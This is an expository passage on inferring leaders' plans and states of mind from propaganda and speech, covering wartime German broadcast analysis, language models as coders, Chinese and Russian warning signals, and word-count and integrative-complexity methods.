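George's 1959 book on wartime inferences from German propaganda supports recording whether something occurs at all. Krippendorff found in it many convincing examples of predictions based only on whether a speech or newscast contained a particular reference, even though such references were too rare to matter in any statistical test. This makes sense if the source chooses its words for effect. A ministry that orders announcers to stop mentioning a new weapon may change one word in ten thousand, but that change follows directly from a decision. However, the method requires more complete and accurate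 data. If a telling phrase appears in only one broadcast out of 1,000, a random tenth of the broadcasts will miss it nine times out of ten, so the analyst has to read nearly all of them. A single transcription error can also create or remove the indicator.

Osgood developed a third method, *contingency analysis*, to record which themes occur together. Suppose 40 of 100 broadcasts mention the eastern front and 30 mention sacrifice. If the two subjects were unrelated, about 12 broadcasts (40% of 30) would mention both. If 25 do, the source tends to link them, and if only 2 do, it tends to keep them apart. Counting each subject separately would not reveal either pattern. Riley and Stoll give the example of a psychotherapy patient who dissociates thoughts of his mother from thoughts of homosexuality.

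Osgood took such patterns as evidence of associations in the speaker's mind, and supported this with psychological experiments. Krippendorff objected that the counts only describe the text, and that inferring mental associations from them depends on a particular theory of how people think. The theory fits a patient talking freely better than a ministry, which may keep two subjects apart because different departments write about them. The significance tests can also mislead, because they usually assume that texts are independent, and one person's messages are not independent of each other.

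### Why agreement does not make an inference valid

Suppose the propaganda ministry wants to hide a planned summer offensive and has every announcer promise that the army will stay on the defensive. Two coders who record whether each broadcast predicts a defensive summer will agree every time, so alpha is 1. Their codes describe the broadcasts correctly, but an analyst who treats them as a forecast will be wrong, and coding another thousand broadcasts would only make the analyst more confident. A text written to mislead may even be easier to code than an honest one, because its author wants every reader to come away with the same belief.

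Reliability still matters, because codes that vary from coder to coder cannot track anything. Krippendorff holds that reliability sets an upper limit on validity, and he describes an attempt at the University of Illinois to measure validity directly. Researchers took 70 passages of about 300 words, from sources as different as the Bible and a typewriter manual, and analysed each in 55 ways that earlier authors had proposed for predicting a text's effect on readers. The measures reduced to ten underlying factors, most of which nobody could interpret. When readers took tests of interest, comprehension and memory, the results did not correlate satisfactorily with even the four most promising factors, and the researchers suspended that part of the work.

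Mahl objected more specifically to inferring emotion from what people say. He argued that people learn to use speech to get results, so the surface content of a remark depends on what the speaker wants as well as what he feels. A patient who says "I'm frightened" may be frightened, or may want the doctor to stay longer. A frightened patient may say "I feel fine" to go home. Coders could agree completely on how to classify both remarks and still learn little about fear. Computer programs that estimate emotion by counting emotional words have the same problem.

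Mahl therefore measured how speech breaks down. He counted stutters, repetitions, corrected sentences, unfinished sentences, omissions, slips of the tongue and incoherent sounds, and divided the total by the number of words spoken. He treated "ah" separately because it did not rise with anxiety in the same way. According to Krippendorff, Mahl checked the measure against the judgements of experienced clinicians and found a high correlation. Clinicians can be wrong about a patient's anxiety, so this is weaker evidence than an independent record of the anxiety would be. The method also needs recordings or very faithful transcripts, and it is of little use for rehearsed speeches.

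### Language models as coders

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can apply a codebook to far more text than any team of people could read. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same texts and codebooks they had used themselves. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed best, alpha averaged 0.61 among the humans and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between model and human for every model except the oldest. In the other seven, alpha averaged 0.28 among the humans and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between model and human.

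The models also had trouble with the same texts as the humans. In the first group of studies, they matched one human coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% when those two disagreed. Unclear rules caused some of the trouble. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one study, alpha among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two small models got worse, apparently because they could not follow the longer instructions.

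These results are good evidence that recent models can replace careful but untrained human coders. But two coders who agree may both have made the same mistake, whether they are two people or a model and a person.

Even a fairly accurate coder can distort a comparison if its errors are uneven. For example, a model might code 10,000 broadcasts from March and 10,000 from April, with 20% in each month truly calling for sacrifice. It detects 90% of these calls in both months. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other broadcasts in March, but 15% in April, because farm programmes have begun to describe the sowing season in military language. The model therefore puts the share of broadcasts calling for sacrifice at 22% in March and 30% in April. Its codes are correct for 94% of the March broadcasts and 86% of the April ones, but the increase is entirely false, and coding more broadcasts would not remove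 it.

Error rates that stay the same in both months make real changes look smaller. If the March error rates applied in both months, a true rise of 20 percentage points would appear as 17, and a small rise might go unnoticed.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, and used the resulting 13 million codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models they tested, and about half were wrong with small models. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models, and it was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. The risk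 did not correlate with how well human coders agreed on the task, so a high alpha did not indicate a lower risk.

Baumann and colleagues treated human codes as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues dispute that assumption, because a human code for an ambiguous text may be no better than the model's. Some of the 31% may therefore be errors in the human codes, and newer models may well do better. Baumann and colleagues' warning about deliberate abuse is harder to discount. A researcher who chose among the models and a handful of rewordings of the instructions could find a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no true effect. Krippendorff described the same freedom in 1967, in the choice of categories rather than instructions to a model.

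A random sample of texts that people have coded by hand can remove the bias:

corrected share = model's share for all texts + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose coders read 500 of the April broadcasts and find about 60 false alarms and 10 misses. The model's share in the sample is 30% and the coders' is 20%, so the corrected share for April is 30 + (20 − 30), or 20%. In March they find about 20 false alarms and 10 misses, which lowers the share from 22% to 20%, and the false increase disappears. The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Hand-coding only the texts on which several models disagree is a good way to find gaps in a codebook, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend, but those texts would misrepresent the model's usual errors.

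The more accurate the model is, the more it reduces the margin of error. In April, the corrected figure has a margin of about 3.2 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 3.5 points that the 500 hand codes would give alone. In March, when the model made fewer mistakes, the margin is about 2.1 points.

Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under any reasonable codebook. If 25 of 100 broadcasts clearly call for sacrifice and 10 more could be read either way, the share calling for sacrifice lies between 25% and 35%.

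Baumann and colleagues found that the statistical correction methods they tested brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human codes and no model codes kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without correction. But a sample of that size will miss many small changes, and an analyst watching for a surprise attack may fear a missed change more than a false alarm.

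## Inferring a government's plans from its propaganda and official statements

After coders confirm that German announcers stopped giving dates in April, the analyst still has to infer what the leaders are planning. George distinguished two methods for doing this, one direct and one indirect.

### The direct and the indirect method

The direct method relies on a past pattern. If one kind of broadcast has usually come before one kind of action, the analyst expects that action when such broadcasts return, even if no one can explain the connection.

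Harold Graves, a senior officer of the FCC's monitoring service, gave Congress an example of such reasoning in 1944. A boy comes home from a fight, and when his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair. His parents then know he lost. Graves argued that German atrocity stories were likewise a possible sign that the war was going badly for Germany. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo of the service's successor, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, objects that the congressmen knew how boys talk about fights but had no such experience of German radio. To persuade them, Graves might have had to cite earlier occasions when German media had used atrocity stories to draw attention away from defeats.

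Some early analysts hoped to find a single pattern in the propaganda that preceded German attacks. Hans Fritzsche, a leading German propagandist, later gave this idea some support when he described to the Nuremberg tribunal how propaganda had prepared the way for some of these attacks. But Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 without first running a press campaign against it. A pattern from the years of easy victories could also stop holding once Germany was losing, because its leaders then had different reasons for what they told the public.

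In the indirect method, the analyst asks why the source would choose these words. George reconstructed the method after the war from the analysts' reports, many of which set out their evidence and reasoning. In his model, the situation shapes what the leaders expect, and their expectations shape their policy. The propagandist takes his aims from that policy and picks techniques and content to suit them. The analyst starts with the content and works backwards. Several explanations are possible at each step, so the analyst imagines what the broadcasts would have been like if each were true, and discards those that don't fit the actual broadcasts.

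In the April example, the analyst would first ask why the propagandist talked about endurance instead of dates. If every station changed on the same day, an order from above is a better explanation than a new department head's tastes, which would have changed only one station. The analyst would then ask what the leaders expected when they gave the order. They may doubt that the army can advance, or they may want Moscow to believe that it can't. If they wanted to fool Moscow, the broadcasts in Russian should have changed at least as much as those in German. If only the German ones changed, the leaders were probably lowering hopes at home, which suggests that they expect no great victory this summer.

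A long chain of inferences like this is fragile. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the whole chain has only about a 51% chance of being right.

The method also assumes that the propagandist knows what the leaders intend. Doob (1950), in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, examined some 6,800 pages of the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, and found every indication that Goebbels knew about military plans. His directives told officials when to begin, strengthen or end a campaign, so a sudden change across many stations probably reflected a decision. But he never gained the complete control over propaganda that he wanted. The Foreign Office, the army and other agencies kept quarrelling with him about it, and an analyst could mistake the effects of a quarrel for a change of plan.

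### Dating a secret weapon

From June 1943, German propaganda promised the public a weapon that would avenge the Allied air raids. The immediate aim was obviously to raise morale, because the raids were damaging it and Germany seemed to have no answer to them. But a bluff would also have raised morale for a while, and the Allies needed to know whether the weapon existed. George notes that even after the Allies had found suspected launching sites in northern France, some senior officers thought the sites were a hoax to draw bombers away from better targets.

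In November 1943 a British analyst concluded that the weapon was real. Krippendorff quotes George's account of the analyst's reasoning, which depended on two generalisations. One was that German propagandists never deliberately misled the German people about an increase in German power. The other was that Goebbels did not make an important promise long before he expected to keep it, because people would resent a broken promise. The analyst put the limit at about three months. A promise in June therefore meant Goebbels expected the weapon by about September. When it had not appeared by autumn, the analyst inferred that there had been an unexpected delay.

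He also inferred roughly when the trouble had occurred, from two periods in which the promises stopped.

| Dates in 1943 | What German propaganda did | What had happened just before |
|---|---|---|
| 19–28 August | Dropped all mention of the new weapon, then resumed with weaker promises | On 17 August British aircraft bombed the weapons station at Peenemünde |
| 11–17 September | Dropped it again, then resumed with promises that were weaker still | On 7–8 September Allied aircraft bombed suspected launching sites near Boulogne and Calais |

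The analyst could find no other events to explain the silences. Officials told him about the raids only after he had dated the delays, so he could not have fitted his dates to them. This makes the case much stronger evidence for the method than an after-the-fact explanation would be.

The silences might also have been a security measure. Doob reports that Goebbels censored news about plans for secret weapons because it would help the enemy, and the bombing of a research station might have led him to tighten security. But a security order does not easily explain why the promises were weaker when they resumed. Leaders who no longer knew when the weapon would be ready would have had good reason to promise less.

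Goebbels' diary partly confirms the inference. On 10 September he wrote that, according to Hitler, the raids had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks. The first V-1 flying bombs did not hit England until June 1944. The analyst could therefore infer when German leaders expected to use the weapon, but their expectations were far too optimistic.

The generalisation about broken promises worked because Goebbels was addressing his own public, whose trust he needed to keep. An analyst could not have applied it to a German broadcast aimed at Britain. According to Doob, Goebbels wrote in the spring of 1943 that firm propaganda would somewhat spoil the English appetite for an invasion. He could threaten the British with anything that might frighten them, without caring whether they later felt deceived.

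### Missed signs and deliberate silence

In 1942 the FCC's analysts tried to work out where German leaders expected the Allies to land, but they missed the signs of German concern about North Africa, where the Allies landed that November. According to the CIA's review of George's book, British analysts had been told to look for such signs, but the Americans had not. The Americans kept looking for German views on a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

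If a codebook has categories for France and Norway but not Algeria, coders will file remarks about Algeria under "other", and a sudden rise in such remarks may go unnoticed. But an analyst who knows that a landing in Africa is coming may read anxiety into routine news from Algiers. One solution is to have someone who knows the plan choose which subjects to record, and have people who don't know it do the coding.

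Leaders may also decide not to prepare the public for a plan, to keep it secret. How much preparation they need depends on how people at home will react. If an action would disturb the public, the government has reason to get people used to the idea first, which may give the plan away. George's examples of such actions include a shocking declaration of war, the use of a weapon that violates the public's moral values, and the arrest of prominent leaders for treason. A victorious battle or an increase in food rations needs no preparation. Leaders who doubt that an action will succeed have a further reason for silence, since people who expected nothing will be less disappointed if it fails.

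Military offensives are therefore hard to predict from propaganda. An offensive is usually welcome news at home, but by 1943 German leaders had reason to doubt that another one in Russia would succeed. Their plan was a compromise. In his order of 13 March, Hitler spoke only of taking the initiative on certain parts of the front. On 7 May Goebbels wrote that a limited offensive towards Kursk would start soon, although Hitler might wait to see whether the Russians attacked first. The offensive began on 5 July. Yet in late May an American general had returned from conferences in Washington with the appraisal that Germany was about to attack on a "monstrous" scale and try to knock Russia out of the war. The size of the offensive mattered most, and a prediction only of whether Germany would attack would have missed it.

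Propaganda can still help analysts after a surprise. The CIA's review mentions that inferring the aims of a major action once it has begun is valuable to policy makers. A government that has just attacked must explain itself to its own people, and it may describe its aims as limited or prepare the public for a long war.

### How often the analysts were right

According to FBIS, George compared the FCC's inferences with captured German documents, particularly Goebbels' diary, and concluded that 81% were accurate. The CIA's review notes that this percentage covers only the inferences that could be scored. Suppose analysts made 200 inferences and the German records settled 100 of them, of which 81 were right. The analysts' overall accuracy would be 40.5% if the other 100 were all wrong and 90.5% if they were all right.

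There is no reason to think that the unscored inferences were of the same kind as the scored ones. Goebbels dictated pages about what he wanted his propaganda to achieve, so his diary is especially useful for checking inferences about his aims. These were also the easiest inferences to make, because they required only one step back from the broadcasts. If 70 of the 100 scored inferences concerned aims and the analysts got 66 of them right, they would need to get only 15 of the other 30 right to reach 81%. Policy makers who relied on that figure might then trust predictions of military action that were right only half the time.

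Some checks are less conclusive than others. George had fairly direct evidence in a case about captured airmen. Japan had court-martialled Allied airmen and executed some of them, and the German press reported the strong language that Japanese and Italian officials used about such prisoners. Goebbels wrote on 10 May 1943 that Hitler did not intend to follow the Japanese example, and that the press must not suggest to Germans that he would. In another case, German broadcasts to Brazil changed in 1942, and German submarines sank five Brazilian ships on 15 August. Hitler had approved a strong submarine attack in May, but George found no document that linked the broadcasts to it. The change in tone may have been part of the plan, or it may simply have reflected worsening relations.

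Goebbels's diary also comes from an interested source. Doob warns that Goebbels was too crafty to confide fully in a secretary and must have had a future audience in mind. Spot checks suggested that the diary matched his propaganda. For example, an entry of 11 November 1943 about British hopes of a German collapse corresponds to a Berlin editorial of the same day. But Goebbels liked to boast and may have presented improvised decisions as deliberate strategy.

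The figure of 81% would be hard to interpret without a comparison, even if the records were perfect. Someone who predicted every week that Germany would launch no major new offensive would nearly always have been right, but of no use to the Allies. The score also leaves out events that analysts never thought to look for, because it counts only the inferences they made.

Forrest E. Morgan later applied the method to a different government, with adjustments for culture and ideology, in *Big Eagle, Little Dragon* (2012), a study of North Vietnamese propaganda during Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign of 1965–68. According to a summary by the bookseller AbeBooks, he concluded that the bombing had little effect on Hanoi's calculations. This would help explain why the campaign failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. But Morgan already knew that the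 campaign had failed, so his result supports the method less strongly than the British analyst's dates do.

### Reading coded language in the Soviet press

The wartime analysts knew Goebbels' habits well. When the monitoring service resumed its analysis in 1947 and concentrated on communist media, its staff had to learn the habits of other sources. An undated CIA memo asked for retrospective studies of Soviet propaganda, arguing that sound analysis of current propaganda depended on them. Analysts also built files of leaders' past statements so they could check whether a phrase was new.

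Analysts paid close attention to who was speaking. Hans Speier, who led the FCC's German section during the war, required analysts to distinguish between levels of authority in the commentary they read. FBIS traces his approach to a 1941 essay by the philosopher Leo Strauss on how to read texts from repressive societies. Strauss was concerned with writers who hid their meaning to avoid persecution. Myron Rush, a former FBIS analyst, suggested that Soviet leaders also hid meanings in the press, to communicate with lower-ranking officials. He called this "esoteric communication", meaning texts whose deepest meaning only part of the audience can grasp. This idea gave foreign analysts a reason to read dull speeches closely, because officials were reading them to learn which policy was winning.

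In speeches for Stalin's seventieth birthday in December 1949, all the members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, praised him extravagantly. Krippendorff describes how Leites, Bernaut and Garthoff looked for differences in the praise. Some phrases, such as those that called Stalin a father, belonged to the image of him that the party offered to ordinary people, while others, such as "leader of the party", belonged to a more restrained image for party members. The researchers argued that men who were politically close to Stalin could safely use less of the crude flattery.

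Krippendorff turned their counts into a measure of political distance:

distance = (popular references + ½ × ambiguous references) / all references

A speaker who made 6 popular references, 2 ambiguous ones and 2 restrained ones would score (6 + 1)/10, or 0.7. Vyacheslav Molotov scored 0.10, Lavrenty Beria 0.14 and Georgy Malenkov 0.18. The next member scored 0.53, and Nikita Khrushchev had the highest score, 0.96.

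Krippendorff considers the power struggle after Stalin's death in 1953 a clear confirmation. It fits in that Malenkov, Beria and Molotov were the leading figures at first. But Beria was arrested within four months, and Khrushchev, who had the highest score, ended up in charge. A low score also doesn't seem to have meant that Stalin trusted the speaker, since he had removed Molotov as foreign minister nine months before the birthday and had let the police arrest Molotov's wife. The speeches probably reveal rank, or what a man of a given rank felt free to say. Diplomats could already judge rank from the order in which newspapers listed the leaders, so it is unclear how much the speeches added.

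Claims made in hindsight need similar caution. CIA's *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda* (1951) states that analysts could have predicted the 1948 break between Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, and the Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties. To test this claim, a researcher would have to list the supposed warning signs and count how often they appeared in Soviet propaganda about countries that stayed loyal.

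### The ladder of Chinese warnings

Between 1958 and 1971 the Chinese Foreign Ministry issued 496 "serious warnings" about alleged American intrusions. FBIS notes that China had not retaliated after any of the first 495, so analysts could safely expect nothing to follow the 496th. If each warning had carried even a 1% chance of retaliation, the probability of no retaliation after any of the 495 would have been 0.99⁴⁹⁵, or about 0.7%.

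In December 1978, by contrast, the files showed China threatening Vietnam in language it had not used since its 1962 war with India. China invaded two months later. This evidence is limited because it rests on a single earlier war, and because a few phrases in any long statement will be rare by chance. The match would be more convincing if analysts had listed the dangerous phrases in advance. Even so, the indicator had a good record, with no false alarms in sixteen years.

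Both examples involve an official Chinese warning, so readers can infer very little from the word "warning" alone. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, distinguish such statements using a hierarchy of authority based on who makes a statement and in what form.

| Channel | From least to most authoritative |
|---|---|
| Government | Foreign Ministry spokesman; Foreign Ministry statement; government statement |
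| *People's Daily*, the party newspaper | Commentator article; editorial; editorial department article |
| Party and state leaders | Provincial leader; Politburo member or minister; member of the Politburo's Standing Committee or premier; party leader or president |
| Army | District commander; regional commander; head of the General Staff Department; Central Military Commission |

As a dispute worsens, China moves up this ladder and makes its threats more explicit. It typically explains why force would be justified, presents it as a last resort, and warns the opponent not to mistake Chinese restraint for weakness. It usually makes military preparations openly at the same time. The aim is to deter the opponent and, if that fails, to justify the attack. Godwin and Miller point out that Washington has a ladder too. It may first say that no option is off the table, and later that it may have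 no option but force.

A ladder goes out of date when institutions change. China replaced its military regions and abolished the General Staff Department in 2016, so an analyst would have to revise the army's part of this ladder before using it after that.

Godwin and Miller find the warning pattern before each major Chinese use of force they list: in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. But China also used it in five episodes that did not lead to war, during the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965–68 and in disputes over Taiwan in 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04. By this count, four of nine episodes ended in major force, a far higher proportion than for the "serious warnings", but an analyst who predicted war each time would have been wrong five times.

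The peaceful cases don't show that China was bluffing. China threatened to attack if American troops invaded North Vietnam. They never invaded, so nobody found out whether China would have carried out the threat. The threat may even have been sincere and helped to keep them out. To predict war, an analyst has to judge what the country being warned will do as well as what the warning means.

The classifications are also uncertain. For example, in 1995–96 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, which some people might count as a use of force. Nine episodes are too few for a reliable percentage, especially when the researchers who described the pattern also chose the cases.

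The absence of high-level warnings is somewhat reassuring, because China has rarely fought without them. The possible exception is January 1974, when it seized islands in the Paracels from South Vietnam. But Godwin and Miller note that Beijing had threatened force earlier that month over South Vietnamese troops in another island group, the Spratlys. They think China would choose a surprise attack only if it could win quickly and leave its opponent unable to respond. South Vietnam in 1974 was losing its American protection and nearly fit that description. The absence of warnings is therefore less reassuring when the target is weak and isolated.

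### Why unofficial outlets mislead

Chinese newspapers and websites carry many threats that do not come from the government. Godwin and Miller treat *People's Daily* as the only authoritative source of press commentary on international disputes, but only certain kinds of its articles express the party leadership's views. Army authors now debate foreign policy in public. Leaders' remarks to foreign journalists are authoritative, but Beijing has not checked the wording or the translation.

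An outlet that competes for readers may threaten war in almost any dispute. Suppose a nationalist tabloid does so in 95% of the crises that end in force and 80% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Suppose also that the government formally threatens force in 60% of the crises that end in it and 10% of the others, a ratio of 6. An analyst who starts with a 10% probability of force should raise it to about 12% after reading a threat in the tabloid, and to 40% after reading a formal government threat. Someone who mistakes the tabloid's threats for government policy will raise a false alarm in four out of five peaceful crises.

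Analysts of Soviet media faced a related problem in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, allowed more disagreement in the press. When the press was strictly controlled, an unexpected opinion in a Soviet newspaper had suggested a change of policy or a dispute among the leaders, but now it might only be an editor's own view. FBIS recommended that its analysts work out the new rules by which editors selected material. It also recalled that in 1956, when the Soviet media changed under Khrushchev, analysts had wondered whether they would soon be out of work, but systematic study of the press had become more important instead. Analysts could not use their old files as a baseline for the new conditions, and until they had built another one, they needed to treat unusual statements as weaker evidence than before.

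### Russia's denials before February 2022

Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22 while its officials repeatedly denied that it would invade. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said on 10 January that Russia had no intention of attacking. The ambassador in Washington was still denying any such plan on 20 February, four days before Russian forces invaded.

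These denials were poor evidence of peaceful intentions, even though they came from senior officials and were clear and consistent. Like the German government in the April example, Russia had reason to deny a plan whether or not it had one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Some of the officials may also have been sincere. The *Financial Times* reported a year later that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had learnt of the invasion only hours before it began.

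Other Russian statements were more revealing. In December Russia published draft treaties that would have barred Ukraine from joining NATO and required the alliance to withdraw forces from eastern Europe. Vladimir Putin then threatened "military-technical" measures if the West continued its policies. On 15 February he described events in the Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where Russia backed separatists, as genocide. As in the Chinese cases, the government was justifying force while denying any wish to use it. But a government that only wanted to frighten the West into concessions might have made the same statements.

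The troops were ambiguous in the same way, since a bluff also requires a visible army. Smaller preparations were more informative. Reuters reported on 28 January, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies near the border, although a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Stored blood keeps for only a few weeks and adds little to a threat unless the other side learns of it, so a government that planned to fight would need it far more than one that was bluffing.

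On 15 February the Russian Defence Ministry announced that some units were returning to their bases. Others could check this claim, unlike a denial of intent. The next day American officials said that Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops. This deception fitted a planned attack better than a bluff, because a government that uses its army to force concessions wants everyone to believe the army is still there.

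American and British officials, who also had secret intelligence about Russian planning, warned that an invasion was coming. French intelligence was more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but they had assumed that Putin expected it too.

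## Inferring emotion and state of mind from wording

The French services had misjudged Putin's state of mind. Some psychologists try to infer a state of mind from how a person speaks rather than what the person claims. They theorize that people choose their claims carefully but pay less attention to their pauses, pronouns and the way they connect ideas. If that is right, style is closer to one of Jervis's indices than a denial is, because a source that can easily lie may find it hard to change its whole manner of speaking.

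Even a habit of speech that nobody controls can have several causes, though. Tiredness, hurry and fear can all break up a sentence.

### Speech disturbances and anxiety

In *Disturbances and Silences in the Patient's Speech in Psychotherapy*, Mahl (1956) counted speech disturbances, such as stutters and broken sentences, as a measure of patients' anxiety. Suppose a patient says, "I saw my brother yesterday, and he, he was fine. We talked about the ... he wants to sell the house." A coder would mark one repetition and one unfinished sentence in 20 words, a rate of 10 disturbances per 100 words.

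If this patient usually makes 5 disturbances per 100 words, the rate has doubled, but the passage is too short to show much. If disturbances occurred at random at the usual rate, about a quarter of all 20-word passages would contain two or more. Fifty in 500 words would be much harder to explain by chance. Even then, the patient might be stumbling because the story of the house is complicated. The analyst could check this by comparing the rate with the patient's rate in an equally complicated story about something that doesn't worry the patient.

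Mahl also measured silence. According to *How silence contributes to the performance of sincerity in psychotherapy*, he divided the seconds a patient was silent by the seconds the patient had available to talk. Mahl counted these silences as breaks in fluency, but the article treats silence as a linguistic device. If patients can pause to make an answer sound heartfelt, they have more control over silence than over a stammer.

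Mahl's check of his measure against clinicians' judgements may be partly circular. Clinicians already take flustered speech as a cue to anxiety, so a judge who hears the stumbles may rate the patient as anxious because of them. A better test would have judges read a transcript with the stumbles removed.

### Counting emotional words

A computer program can look for signs of emotion in a written text, where a patient's hesitation can't be heard, by counting words. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, trace their program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), to the early 1990s. It has lists of words for categories such as positive emotion, anger and family, and calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to each list. A program that counts "happy" and "good" as positive but ignores "not" and "wasn't" would score the nine-word sentence "I'm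 not happy, and it wasn't a good day" as 22% positive emotion and 0% negative.

Such mistakes might cancel out over many texts, and researchers have used the counts to infer from Twitter posts how people's moods change over the day. *The Language of Well-Being* tested whether the counts follow a person's feelings by comparing them with self-reports from 185 students at Washington University in St. Louis. The students wore a device that recorded 30-second clips of their everyday speech, and for a week they reported their emotions four times a day. This gave 1,579 moments with both a report and enough speech to analyse.

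None of LIWC's emotion scores had a significant relationship with what the students reported feeling. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect as small as 0.12, so it would probably have found even a fairly weak relationship. Ratings by people who listened to the recordings matched the students' reports better, with coefficients of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. If we treat 0.37 as an ordinary correlation, a listener could tell whether a student felt better or worse than usual about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

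The listeners could hear tone of voice, which might explain their advantage. But *The Language of Well-Being* also describes a study of Facebook posts by 311 people, in which Kross and colleagues got a similar result from writing. Human judges' ratings of the posts were related to how the people said they felt around the time of each post, but LIWC's scores were not. The posts therefore contained information about emotion that LIWC's word lists missed.

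Some other features of speech were more useful. The students reported more positive emotion when they talked more, whatever the topic (a coefficient of 0.20), and less when they talked about mathematics. Neither feature expresses emotion directly. Students talk more in company, and people tend to be happier in company, so the amount of talk may reflect what a student was doing rather than how the student felt. An analyst who inferred a minister's mood from how much the minister spoke in public would mostly be measuring the minister's schedule.

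Word counts might be better at detecting lasting differences between people, since a researcher can collect much more text from each person. One study, for example, found that depressed people used more words about sadness than anxious people did. *The kernel of truth in text based personality assessment* combined 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and found that the strongest correlations between a personality trait and a LIWC category were only 0.08 to 0.14. At 0.14, someone who uses a category more than most people has about a 54% chance of being above the median on the trait. All 52 categories together explained an average of 5.1% of the variation in personality. Correlations this small can matter in a study of thousands of people, but they reveal very little about any one person.

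A language model can account for negation and the surrounding conversation, so it may detect some of what the Facebook judges noticed. But researchers usually train and test these models against people's reports of their own feelings. If some people habitually understate their distress on questionnaires, a model that matches the questionnaires perfectly will underestimate it.

### Scoring integrative complexity

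*Integrative complexity* measures how many viewpoints a text distinguishes and how well it connects them, regardless of which viewpoint the author prefers. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes a scale from 1 to 7.

| Score | What the coder finds in the passage |
|---|---|
| 1 | One viewpoint, with no legitimate alternative |
| 3 | At least two legitimate viewpoints or dimensions, but no connection between them |
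| 5 | A connection, such as a trade-off or an effect of each on the other |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how several such connections fit together |

The even numbers are for passages that only hint at what the next score requires.

A president might say, "Our neighbour fears our new bases, and we fear its missiles. Each of us arms to feel safe, and so makes the other less safe." The first sentence recognises two viewpoints and treats both fears as real, so it would score 3 on its own. The second explains how each side's fear increases the other's, which raises the passage to 5. To reach 7, the president would have to set this in a wider framework, for example by explaining which kinds of weapons start such a spiral. If the president had instead said, "Everyone agrees that our bases threaten nobody, and our neighbour complains because it wants war", the score would be 1. Coders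 treat phrases such as "everyone agrees" as signs of a possible 1, but don't assign the score on those phrases alone.

Researchers usually draw at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period and average the paragraphs' scores. They leave out quotations, proverbs and ironic remarks. To qualify, a coder must produce scores that correlate with an expert's at 0.85 or higher, which most people manage only after repeated practice.

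A person's complexity score can change a lot. Confederate general Robert E. Lee's averaged 4.60 around the battle of Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 by Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was running out of men and supplies. His score rose again as soon as he had decided to surrender. This fits the theory that prolonged stress uses up the mental resources needed for complex thought.

Written texts also usually score higher than speech, and people score lower when they have little time to prepare, so samples from different periods need a similar mix of documents.

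### Complexity before wars and surprise attacks

Researchers have long hoped that a fall in the complexity of leaders' messages could warn of war. In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 ended in war, while the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. As each crisis approached its climax, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

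A later study of the Cuban crisis by Suedfeld and colleagues found a less simple pattern. Complexity in President Kennedy's inner circle rose as his advisers weighed possible solutions, then fell as options ran out. It did not fall for the president and his brother Robert, the only members of the group who knew of a secret agreement to trade Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey.

*War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) studied speeches to the United Nations about the Middle East from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Their integrative complexity was lower in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, except in Soviet speeches.

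A surprise attack is a harder test, because the attacker has reason to behave as if nothing were about to happen. *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) examined nine twentieth-century crises that ended in one. The attackers' complexity fell between three months before the attack and two to four weeks before it. The victims' complexity rose from that point until one week before the attack, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day. An analyst who noticed one side's complexity falling while the other's was not might have had a few weeks' warning.

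The pattern has exceptions. The University of Maryland's *Predicting Terrorist Attacks by Automating Integrative Complexity* (2017) mentions that Putin's complexity did not drop while he was deciding to seize Crimea. Falls in complexity can also precede confrontations that end peacefully. Raphael's *Integrative Complexity Theory and Forecasting International Crises* (1982) tested the idea on American and Soviet leaders' conflicts over Berlin from 1946 to 1962. Complexity dropped in the months before the 1948 and 1961 crises and rose during them, but neither crisis led to war.

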